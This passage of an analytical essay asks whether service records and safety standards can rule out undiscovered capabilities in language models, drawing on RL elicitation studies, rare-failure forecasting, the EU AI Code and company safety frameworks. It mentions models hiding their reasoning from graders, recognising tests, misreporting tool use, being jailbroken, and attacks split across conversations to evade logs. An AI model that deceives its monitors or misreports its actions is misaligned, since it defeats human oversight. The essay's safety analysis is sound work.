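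Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 1,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000, so the model now succeeds 96% of the time. Somebody who tested it once before training and once after would probably think it had learned something new. If the original model had succeeded only once in a billion attempts, the same training would raise this to about one in 45,000, and the model would still appear incapable.

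Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The model already performs the task fairly reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
- It succeeds rarely, and training makes success common. Many attempts before training would have revealed the capability.
- It would have to complete a long series of unlikely steps. Training helps only in combination with something that gets the model through them, such as a search program, rewards for intermediate steps or tools.
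- It has no way to produce the behaviour, and needs new information or a different kind of training.

They class the first two as exposing a capability. The others involve creating one, although the boundary isn't sharp. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nearly everything would count as reachable. Limiting the number of attempts avoids this, but then whether a capability counts as reachable depends on the limit. A skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for a tester who makes 100 but within reach for one who makes a million.

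### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

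The original models might have been guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The original model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had reduced the number of problems they could solve at all. They also found that training on a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning, so the 1,000 examples from Gemini may have done the same.

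Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the total can fall but argue that it hides real gains. In typical training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one is correct, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the score for 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses other solutions. In their experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the score for one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the score for 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

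Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that during training the model became able to solve some that the original model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained it only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its score when allowed 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems, but a model that failed a problem 256 times before the training may still have been able to solve it. With 95% confidence, its success rate was below about 1.2%, by the same calculation that engineers use for a record without failures. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the apparently new capabilities may therefore have existed before the training but rarely appeared.

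According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), improving old skills can also have much the same effect as adding a new one, because errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could carry out each step before training, but for practical purposes it couldn't solve the problem.

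The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cautious consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may add new behaviour near the edge of its abilities. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can also destroy an ability the original model had, by settling on a wrong approach before the model happens to produce a rare correct one. Testers who examine only the fine-tuned version could miss such an ability.

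### Skills that appear before prompts reveal them

Image models provide more direct evidence that a capability can exist before ordinary prompts reveal it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With plain prompts, some models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others did not succeed at all.

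The researchers then tried to get the same pictures from earlier versions of the models, either by changing the numbers inside the model that represented size and colour or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps, and neither worked much before that. By then, the models had apparently learned to combine size and colour, but not yet how to respond to the prompt. When the researchers put the part of a finished model that processes the prompt into an earlier version, the earlier version could produce the pictures too.

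In a test with photographs of faces, a model never learned to produce pictures of women wearing hats from plain prompts, even after two million training steps. It did produce them when researchers changed its internal numbers. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't make such pictures.

These experiments support the idea that some training merely connects a prompt to an existing skill. They also show that the skill isn't always there, since no method brought it out in the earliest versions. Park and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of generative models in general, but their main results come from simple shapes. Researchers would find it much harder to know which internal numbers to change in a language model.

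### Blame and risk

Whether an evaluation was wrong depends on what it claimed and, for some claims, on whether fine-tuning exposed a capability or created it. Testers who reported that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 27% of the AIME problems were right about that model under those conditions. A further claim that no prompt could get it to 50% would be false if the original model could already reach the solutions, but might be true if the 1,000 fine-tuning examples taught it how. A claim that nobody could get it to 50% by any means, including fine-tuning, would be false in either case.

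When a company keeps its weights private, a dangerous capability that a prompt can expose is riskier than one that requires fine-tuning. Any customer might find the prompt, but the company can decide who may fine-tune the model and on what data.

Once the weights are public, anyone with the necessary computers can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't take it back. Whether the attacker uncovered an old capability or trained a new one makes little difference to the victim. The time and money needed for fine-tuning matter more. The training in *s1* took less than half an hour, while Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of millions of dollars.

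The distinction between revealing a capability and creating one still matters, because creating one usually requires information from somewhere else. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. But only one person or company has to do this work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A novice could then download them, but OpenAI had placed that case outside the scope of the review.

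## Can a language model meet the conditions for proven in use?

A general-purpose chatbot can't meet the standards' conditions for proven in use, but a fixed version of a model that does one narrow job could come close. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, never updates it, and uses it with fixed instructions to sort invoices by department. If clerks check 3 million invoices and find no mistake, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model missorts at most one in a million, as long as the mix of invoices stays the same. These checks wouldn't show whether the model could write malicious software.

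### Earlier work on machine learning

In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) compared five ways of using machine learning under the functional safety standards. They scored each for cost and difficulty, and proven in use tied for the best total because engineers only have to record and evaluate data. But the program file and the microprocessor must stay exactly the same, and the product needs a long history, such as a year or more. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore gave proven in use the worst possible mark for work after retraining, commenting that "relearning is not allowed". They preferred two of the other approaches.

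A company may first run its self-driving cars with a human safety driver, then argue that a good record justifies removing the driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Proven In Use*, warn that this argument fails if the new operating conditions differ substantially from the old ones, and that designers may rely on assumptions they don't know they are making.

Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Engineers could in theory evaluate such software statistically, but this was controversial for safety-related software at the time. None of these works covers language models, and Ladkin expressly excludes them.

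### An unchanged candidate

A developer can keep a model's weights unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check that the file hasn't changed. But a chatbot also includes tools and settings that the developer chooses, and a system prompt that the developer writes to instruct the model before each conversation. Under ISO 26262, a change to configuration data can count as a change to the candidate, so a new system prompt probably could too.

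OpenAI's data show how much the software around a model can affect its behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and measured how often it misbehaved. One kind of misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one.

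Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in service. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to system prompt updates, which users wouldn't necessarily notice.

The conversations came from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, so OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, but ISO 26262 requires at least a year of observation.

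Users also change the product, for example by adding a scaffold such as SWE-agent, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's ability to repair software. If the candidate is the model alone, SWE-agent is a change in its surroundings, and somebody has to analyse the effect on safety. If the candidate includes the scaffold, each new scaffold creates a new candidate with no record of use.

A fine-tuned copy has different weights, so it is a new candidate. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate on those. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers can't do this in detail for a retrained model, so they have to validate the whole system again.

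A developer might still want to reuse part of the old record if there are good reasons to think the new model is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the usual practice of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it, and they propose a method for giving it partial weight. But the method assumes that the system itself stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

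### A specified function

IEC 61508 lets engineers reuse a product only for functions that its record covers. A record could cover a specific function such as sorting invoices. The only function common to all of a chatbot's uses is responding to text, and that description is too broad to distinguish a correct reply from a dangerous one.

Ladkin suggests a more manageable requirement for a model that answers queries from other software: engineers need to know which queries it will receive and whether it answers them accurately. A company can find this out if its own programmers write the queries, but a chatbot's developer can't, because the public writes them.

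The developer can instead specify what the model must never do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. But a record of compliance with such a rule doesn't show why the model complied. The released version of gpt-oss, for example, refused to answer questions about biological threats, but it could answer them well after OpenAI trained it not to refuse. Years of refusals would have been evidence that the released version would keep refusing, but not that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

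### A stable demand profile

The 2016 specification for reused software requires every input combination to occur with the same relative frequency as before. Williams and colleagues list several reasons this won't hold for a chatbot, including new applications, world events, tools from other companies and seasonal changes in use.

They also tested how much such changes matter by predicting misbehaviour from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, these predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent conversations. So even a fairly old sample of conversations can give a rough estimate for common kinds of misbehaviour.

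A record of past use doesn't help with inputs that almost nobody used to send, such as a whole prompt written twice in a row. Once programmers know that repeating the prompt can improve the answers, they can make an application do it every time. *Proven In Use* advises engineers to include rare but expected cases in the demand profile. That advice wouldn't have covered a double prompt, because there was no obvious reason to expect one.

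### Independent demands

A chatbot has an advantage over an operating system here, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. Unless the chatbot carries over notes from earlier conversations, this is much like the way some nuclear protection systems return to a fixed state after every demand. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same question may get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. This randomness doesn't invalidate the calculation, which only needs the overall probability of failure to stay constant.

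The users are a bigger problem. According to Salako and Zhao, failures can cluster because a system's inputs move into a region that causes failures and stay there for a while. Somebody who gets a forbidden answer from a model will probably ask follow-up questions, and other people will copy a prompt that works. Koopman and colleagues similarly object to relying on road tests of self-driving cars, because the statistics assume that failures are random and independent, but some are neither.

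Dependence between conversations can make a record much weaker than its size suggests. Suppose a billion people have 500 conversations each, and each person always asks for things in the same way. The record then contains a billion independent observations instead of 500 billion, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 500 times higher.

### Detecting every failure

Developers don't see everything people do with their models. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, in some cases for privacy or technical reasons. A service record with the same gaps would omit any failures in those uses. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer may see none of that use.

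Even if a conversation is logged, somebody has to recognise the failure. OpenAI used another model to grade the replies. To detect deception, this grader often relies on the reasoning that the first model writes before its answer. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write less of this reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. Users may not notice the failure either. In calculator hacking, the answer may be correct, so the user has little reason to complain.

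Salako and Muhammad point out that companies often collect operational data for other purposes, without the detail a safety assessment needs. A chat log contains the model's replies but not what the user did with them. For example, an attacker could split a cyberattack into small programming questions, ask them in separate conversations, and carry out the attack somewhere else.

Even a perfect log of a model's use does not show a capability that nobody has tried to use. A complete record of GPT-3's attempts at multiplication before July 2020 would have contained mostly failures, and would not have shown that the model could solve such problems with a different prompt.

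### A year of 500 billion conversations

Suppose people have 500 billion conversations with a model in a year, and it is not known to have given serious help with a cyberattack in any of them. Suppose also that the developer would have detected every such case, that the conversations were independent, and that the model didn't change. With 95% confidence, the rate of such cases is then at most 3.0 / 500 billion, or 6 per trillion conversations. This bound applies only to that year's demand profile.

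The following year, somebody publishes a new technique. One conversation in a million uses it, and it succeeds half the time. The new rate of incidents is

r = (1 − a)p + aq

where p is the rate in conversations of the old kind, a is the share of conversations that use the technique, and q is the technique's probability of success. Even if p is zero, r is 0.000001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10 million. That is about 80,000 times the bound. At the same level of use, there would be 250,000 incidents a year, and the first would occur after about two minutes on average.

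The result depends heavily on how many people use the technique. The table assumes that p is zero and q is one half.

| Share using the technique (a) | Uses a year | Incidents a year | Rate compared with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 times |
| 1 in a billion | 500 | 250 | 80 times |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 250,000 | 80,000 times |

The record puts a bound on p, because all its conversations were of the old kind, but not on q. Nobody used the technique that year, so the record would have been equally clean whether the technique always worked or never did. The record also doesn't bound a in later years, because that depends on how many people hear about the technique and want to use it.

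If a few people had already used the technique during the first year, the record would limit only the product aq. A technique that works half the time could have been used at most about six times in the 500 billion conversations. So the record would be good evidence that hardly anyone had used a working technique, but not that no such technique existed.

A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Ten years without an incident would lower the bound on p to 6 in 10 trillion, but the new technique would still cause 5 incidents per 10 million conversations.

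The bound on p also depends on the assumption about detection. If the developer learns of only one incident in 1,000, the bound rises to 6 in a billion. A year without a known incident would then be compatible with as many as 3,000 real ones, even if nobody invented a new technique.

### Do millions of users amount to a search?

A defender of the record could reply that chatbot users send varied requests. Many want something the model doesn't readily provide, and they have different skills, languages and ideas about how to get it. If an easy technique existed, one of them would probably have found it and told others, so a long period without such reports is some evidence that there isn't one.

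Suppose each person who searches for a technique has a probability f of finding it within a year. If N people search independently, the probability that none finds it that year is about e^(−fN). If a million people search and nobody succeeds, f is at most 3 in a million at 95% confidence. That practically rules out a technique that one searcher in 10,000 would find. But if only one in 10 million would find it, there is a 90% chance that a million searchers would all miss it.

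This is better evidence than the bound on p because it concerns new techniques as well as old ones. But N includes only people who try the task, would recognise a success, and would report it. Many people play chess with a chatbot and report the result, but far fewer try to design a pathogen. Fewer still could judge whether the answer was right, and anyone who succeeded would have good reason not to report it. People also copy each other's prompts, so a million users may amount to far fewer independent searchers.

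The known intervals between release and discovery partly support the argument. Users found the chess prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct within days of getting access, and the dialogue prompt for GPT-3 within weeks. Medprompt appeared eight months after GPT-4. A year without a discovery on a popular task would therefore be some evidence that there is none left to make. But even simple ideas can take longer. Kojima and colleagues published the prompt "Let's think step by step" nearly two years after users first got GPT-3 to work through problems in a dialogue.

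These intervals are also misleadingly short, because they cover only techniques that somebody has found. A technique that takes ten years to discover can't yet be on a list that begins with GPT-3 in 2020. Conventional software has a longer history, and the Shellshock flaw went unnoticed for 25 years in a widely used program.

A new model also weakens the evidence from earlier searches. When OpenAI was releasing models every two or three months, each was the latest for much less time than it took to develop Medprompt for GPT-4. People can try their old techniques on a new model immediately, but a technique that failed before may now work. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models released since November 2025 gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. Users who had found that extra computation hardly helped an older model could have wrongly assumed the same of its successor.

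### Errors in ordinary use

Service records are much better evidence of how often a model will make familiar mistakes while people keep using it as before. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. In three releases, their predictions from earlier conversations were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed.

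For GPT-5.4, they compared their method with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall, because many rates had hardly changed. Among the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight of 11. The old model's record was therefore a useful guide to the new one, although it couldn't show which rates were about to change.

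Real conversations also have an advantage over artificial tests, because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, some of which came from users who were informally testing the model.

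Rare failures are much harder to measure this way. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes this limit of OpenAI's method and lists several attempts to adapt the statistics of rare events to language models.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

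Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the risk of failures that don't occur in testing. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Because a model's replies are partly random, a query that it refuses 999 times may produce that behaviour on the next attempt.

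The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to predict the highest ones among a much larger number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

where A and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each time n becomes ten times larger, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

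Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.06%. The negative natural log of this probability falls from 20.1 to 7.4, a factor of about 2.7. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold step, it will be 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.0 for one in 100,000, which are elicitation probabilities of 7% and 37%. The developer should therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that works more than a third of the time, even though every query in the test almost always failed.

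Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, which they could calculate without generating replies. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

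The direction of the error also matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of only the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The probability of a fixed text is a poor measure of the probability of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they generated replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Generating replies takes far more computation than calculating the probability of a fixed text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply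 with less computation, by steering the model towards such replies.

The forecasts mainly assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the highest elicitation probabilities keep following the formula beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study people who change their queries in response to the model's answers, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A developer who had tested a million queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of 500,000 to cover a year of 500 billion conversations.

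In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can fail on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

One possible cause is a rare type of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to get the password, but 0.32% came from a program that had searched for text that would make this particular model reveal it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast was therefore based on the ordinary prompts and was too low for the rare ones. In the earlier formula, the test gave information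 about p but not about aq.

A larger test would have included some of the rare prompts, because they already existed, but it couldn't have included a technique that nobody had invented yet.

Schwarzer and Niekum fix this by fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. In the password game, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But fine-tuning a model already in service would create a new candidate, so the developer could no longer count the old record towards a proven-in-use claim.

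## How do developers and regulators allow for capabilities found later?

The EU lets a company skip some checks on a new model that is similar enough to an older one, but it doesn't grant language models proven-in-use status. Regulators and developers allow for undiscovered capabilities by leaving a safety margin before release and reassessing models afterwards.

### Similarly safe or safer models

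The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules from July 2025. According to the European Commission's overview page, *GPAI code of practice*, the part on safety and security concerns only a small number of companies. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters say they assumed there would be 5 to 15.

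Before releasing such a model, a company normally has to assess its risks, have outside evaluators test it, and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company can skip some of this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It compares the two models separately for each kind of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

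A reference model must meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the Code, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

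For the new model, the company must then show that:

- It can't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill in question. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

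The company must also allow for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, and changing the tools makes it a different version. The Code is therefore about as strict as ISO 26262 in specifying what the claim covers.

A company that makes this case successfully doesn't have to get outside evaluators to test the new model before release or give them access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report or, if the case covers every risk it has identified, update the report every six months. It still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

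*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models of different sizes (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) together. The company can rely on its work on Opus for Sonnet too if it can show that Opus is safe and if Sonnet has similar safeguards.

Suppose somebody finds a scaffold that lets the reference model carry out a serious cyberattack. The reference model may then lose its status. If it does, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the checks it skipped. This period applies only to the skipped checks. If the discovery undermines the company's reasons for accepting the new model's risks, the company must reassess them within a reasonable time and may have to restrict or withdraw the new model.

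### How the Code compares with proven in use

| | Similarly safe or safer model | Proven in use |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | A different, usually older model | The product's own service record |
| Amount of use required | None | Up to 1.2 billion hours without an incident (ASIL D) |
| Similarity required | Benchmark scores no higher, and no materially different route to harm | The same or a very similar product and conditions of use |
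| Knowledge of failures | No reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable | Records good enough to reveal failures |
| What ends the reliance | The reference model loses its status | A change that undermines safety, or too many incidents |

The biggest difference is that the Code requires no record of use. A model that went on sale the day before the Code appeared can be a reference model even if hardly anyone has used it. The condition about reasonable grounds excludes models with known problems, but a company that monitors a model poorly will know of fewer problems.

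Benchmark scores also don't reliably show that two models are similar, because models with the same score may respond very differently to a new technique. In Project Zero's repeat of Meta's Buffer Overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally badly without tools, but only GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly with the Naptime scaffold. Someone who compared only the scores without tools would have thought the models equally harmless. The Code partly guards against this mistake by requiring the company to compare general ability too, where GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger, and to use good elicitation in its tests.

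Small differences between models could also accumulate. The Code doesn't state explicitly whether a model that qualified through similarity can become the reference for the next one. If it can, ten models in a row might each score one point higher than the last, and the tenth would be ten points above the only model that outsiders had tested. The 61508 Association expects suppliers to justify with numbers any combining of hours from several software versions, while the Code specifies only a "sufficiently wide" safety margin.

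### Earlier models as evidence in company documents

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary "if the model is considered similarly safe or safer". This exemption removes the need for an updated report, not for a test, and it depends on similarity to another model rather than on a period without serious incidents.

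Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on a real service record. It claims that "Experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely" in the models it covers. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and "pervasive" means it does so generally, not just in particular contexts.

Experience with earlier models is relevant here because the claim concerns what a model tends to do, not what it could do. But each new model is a new candidate, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". The company also bases its conclusion on an examination of how it trained these particular models and on direct tests of their behaviour, so experience with earlier models supplements the tests but doesn't replace them.

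Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives past incidents a narrower role. When a model is capable enough for dangerous misuse, the company considers "the historical incidence and severity of related events" in judging whether its safeguards are adequate. This is a sensible use of the record because the question is how often something goes wrong in practice, but the record can include only misuse that somebody detected.

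None of these passages says that a new model needs less testing because an older one caused no serious incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does say that the company will "likely analyze similar models collectively rather than individually", and requires it to justify each grouping. Grouping could help with later discoveries, because a technique that works on one model is worth trying on the others in the group.

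### Safety margins

All three companies define capability thresholds, levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless it had stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give a warning if a model might reach a capability threshold before the company next assesses it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the capability threshold and prepares a response, usually more safeguards. If the capability threshold still seems distant, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead.

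Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. If new techniques add about three points a month to its score and the next assessment is six months away, the alert threshold should be no higher than 42%. If poor elicitation may have hidden another 10 points, the threshold should be no higher than 32%.

Choosing these numbers is the hard part. The European Commission requires a margin that accounts for poor elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, but doesn't say how large it should be. A margin based on typical gains would be too small in exceptional cases. With a margin large enough to allow for GPT-4 Turbo's rise from almost zero to a perfect score on the Buffer Overflow tests, almost any model would have counted as dangerous.

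OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", on what people may later get the model to do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended a similar presumption for software.

### How hard testers should try

A company can justify a smaller margin if its testers have tried hard to bring out the model's capabilities. Under the Code, they must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by varying the prompts, tools, scaffold and inference compute, and by fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must be at least as good as that of people who might misuse the model. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use, including those that people already use with similar models.

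The Code also says that testers need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that make scores artificially low. It says 20 business days is enough time for most risks and test methods. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) similarly recommend that testers separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals and broken tools.

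METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that seven covered elicitation and nine covered when or how often to test. xAI's and NVIDIA's policies covered neither.

Good elicitation would have prevented some earlier misleading results, such as those from tests in which models had no tools. But testers can use only the techniques they know or can invent in the time available. Medprompt, for example, appeared eight months after GPT-4, while a testing period of 20 business days lasts about one month.

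Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. It may therefore count its own experience of using models in research as evidence about this capability. This is closer to a valid argument from use than most, because the people using the model are experts who want it to succeed and would notice if it did. But they could still miss a technique that another company discovers later.

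### What triggers a new assessment?

A newly discovered prompt doesn't change the model, so a company that reassesses only modified models would have no reason to respond to it. The European Commission addresses this by requiring a company to update its risk report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Those grounds include further training, new tools, more inference compute, and serious incidents or near misses. They also include better evaluation methods and any development suggesting that the old assessment was materially inaccurate, which would cover a new prompt.

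If the company plans to change a released model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before making the change. After an unexpected discovery, it only has to act within a "reasonable amount of time". Incidents have much stricter deadlines, but these don't apply to a dangerous capability that hasn't yet caused harm. The company must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

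The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a more capable model will replace them within a month or nothing about their capabilities, tendencies or tools has changed. The last exception is awkward because a company that hasn't looked for new capabilities in an unchanged model can easily conclude that there are none.

OpenAI follows these rules for models covered by the AI Act. Its reasons for an update include further training, riskier uses and serious incidents. OpenAI may also run quicker tests when it releases an updated version or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. A new scaffold could be such a reason, although the framework doesn't mention new scaffolds. When OpenAI revised its separate Preparedness Framework in 2025, it announced an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges" in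 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, so it has to reconsider even models it hasn't changed. The report must include test results and other evidence for each model, but Anthropic doesn't say it will repeat old tests with new techniques. It promises an extra analysis between reports only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic could therefore wait until the next regular report to consider a new technique that works on an old model.

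An earlier version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, dealt more directly with fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It required a full assessment once six months' worth of these methods had accumulated.

Google DeepMind reassesses a model mainly when the model changes. It carries out a full assessment before the first public release. It repeats the assessment for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, if it believes the change could undermine its case for accepting the risks. To detect such changes, it compares versions on general benchmarks after each round of further training and may run a light version of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also draws on monitoring after release, and may test more often if progress is so fast that its safety margin no longer seems adequate.

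### Monitoring and outside evaluators

The Code's suggestions for monitoring a released model include collecting users' feedback, watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and paying people who find flaws. Payment is particularly useful because it encourages people to search for flaws deliberately, whereas feedback mostly records ordinary use.

Anthropic rewards people who find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has also built an automated system to search for jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with the reward programmes it had run for its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. In October, it announced that the system had met its goal of matching or exceeding what the participants could find together. This goal comes from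 a roadmap of public aims, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company doesn't regard these aims as hard commitments.

These searches test whether the filters can keep people from using a capability, but they don't directly test whether the model has capabilities that Anthropic doesn't know about. Evaluators who can use the model without its filters should test for those.

Once a model is released, the European Commission requires the company to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning that both versions write before answering. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore try a new technique when it appears,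 without waiting for the company to test it. These requirements don't apply to models that count as similarly safe or safer, so a capability that exists only in such a model is less likely to be found.

Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders instead review its Risk Report and publish comments on the evidence and reasoning. Anthropic commits to this review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

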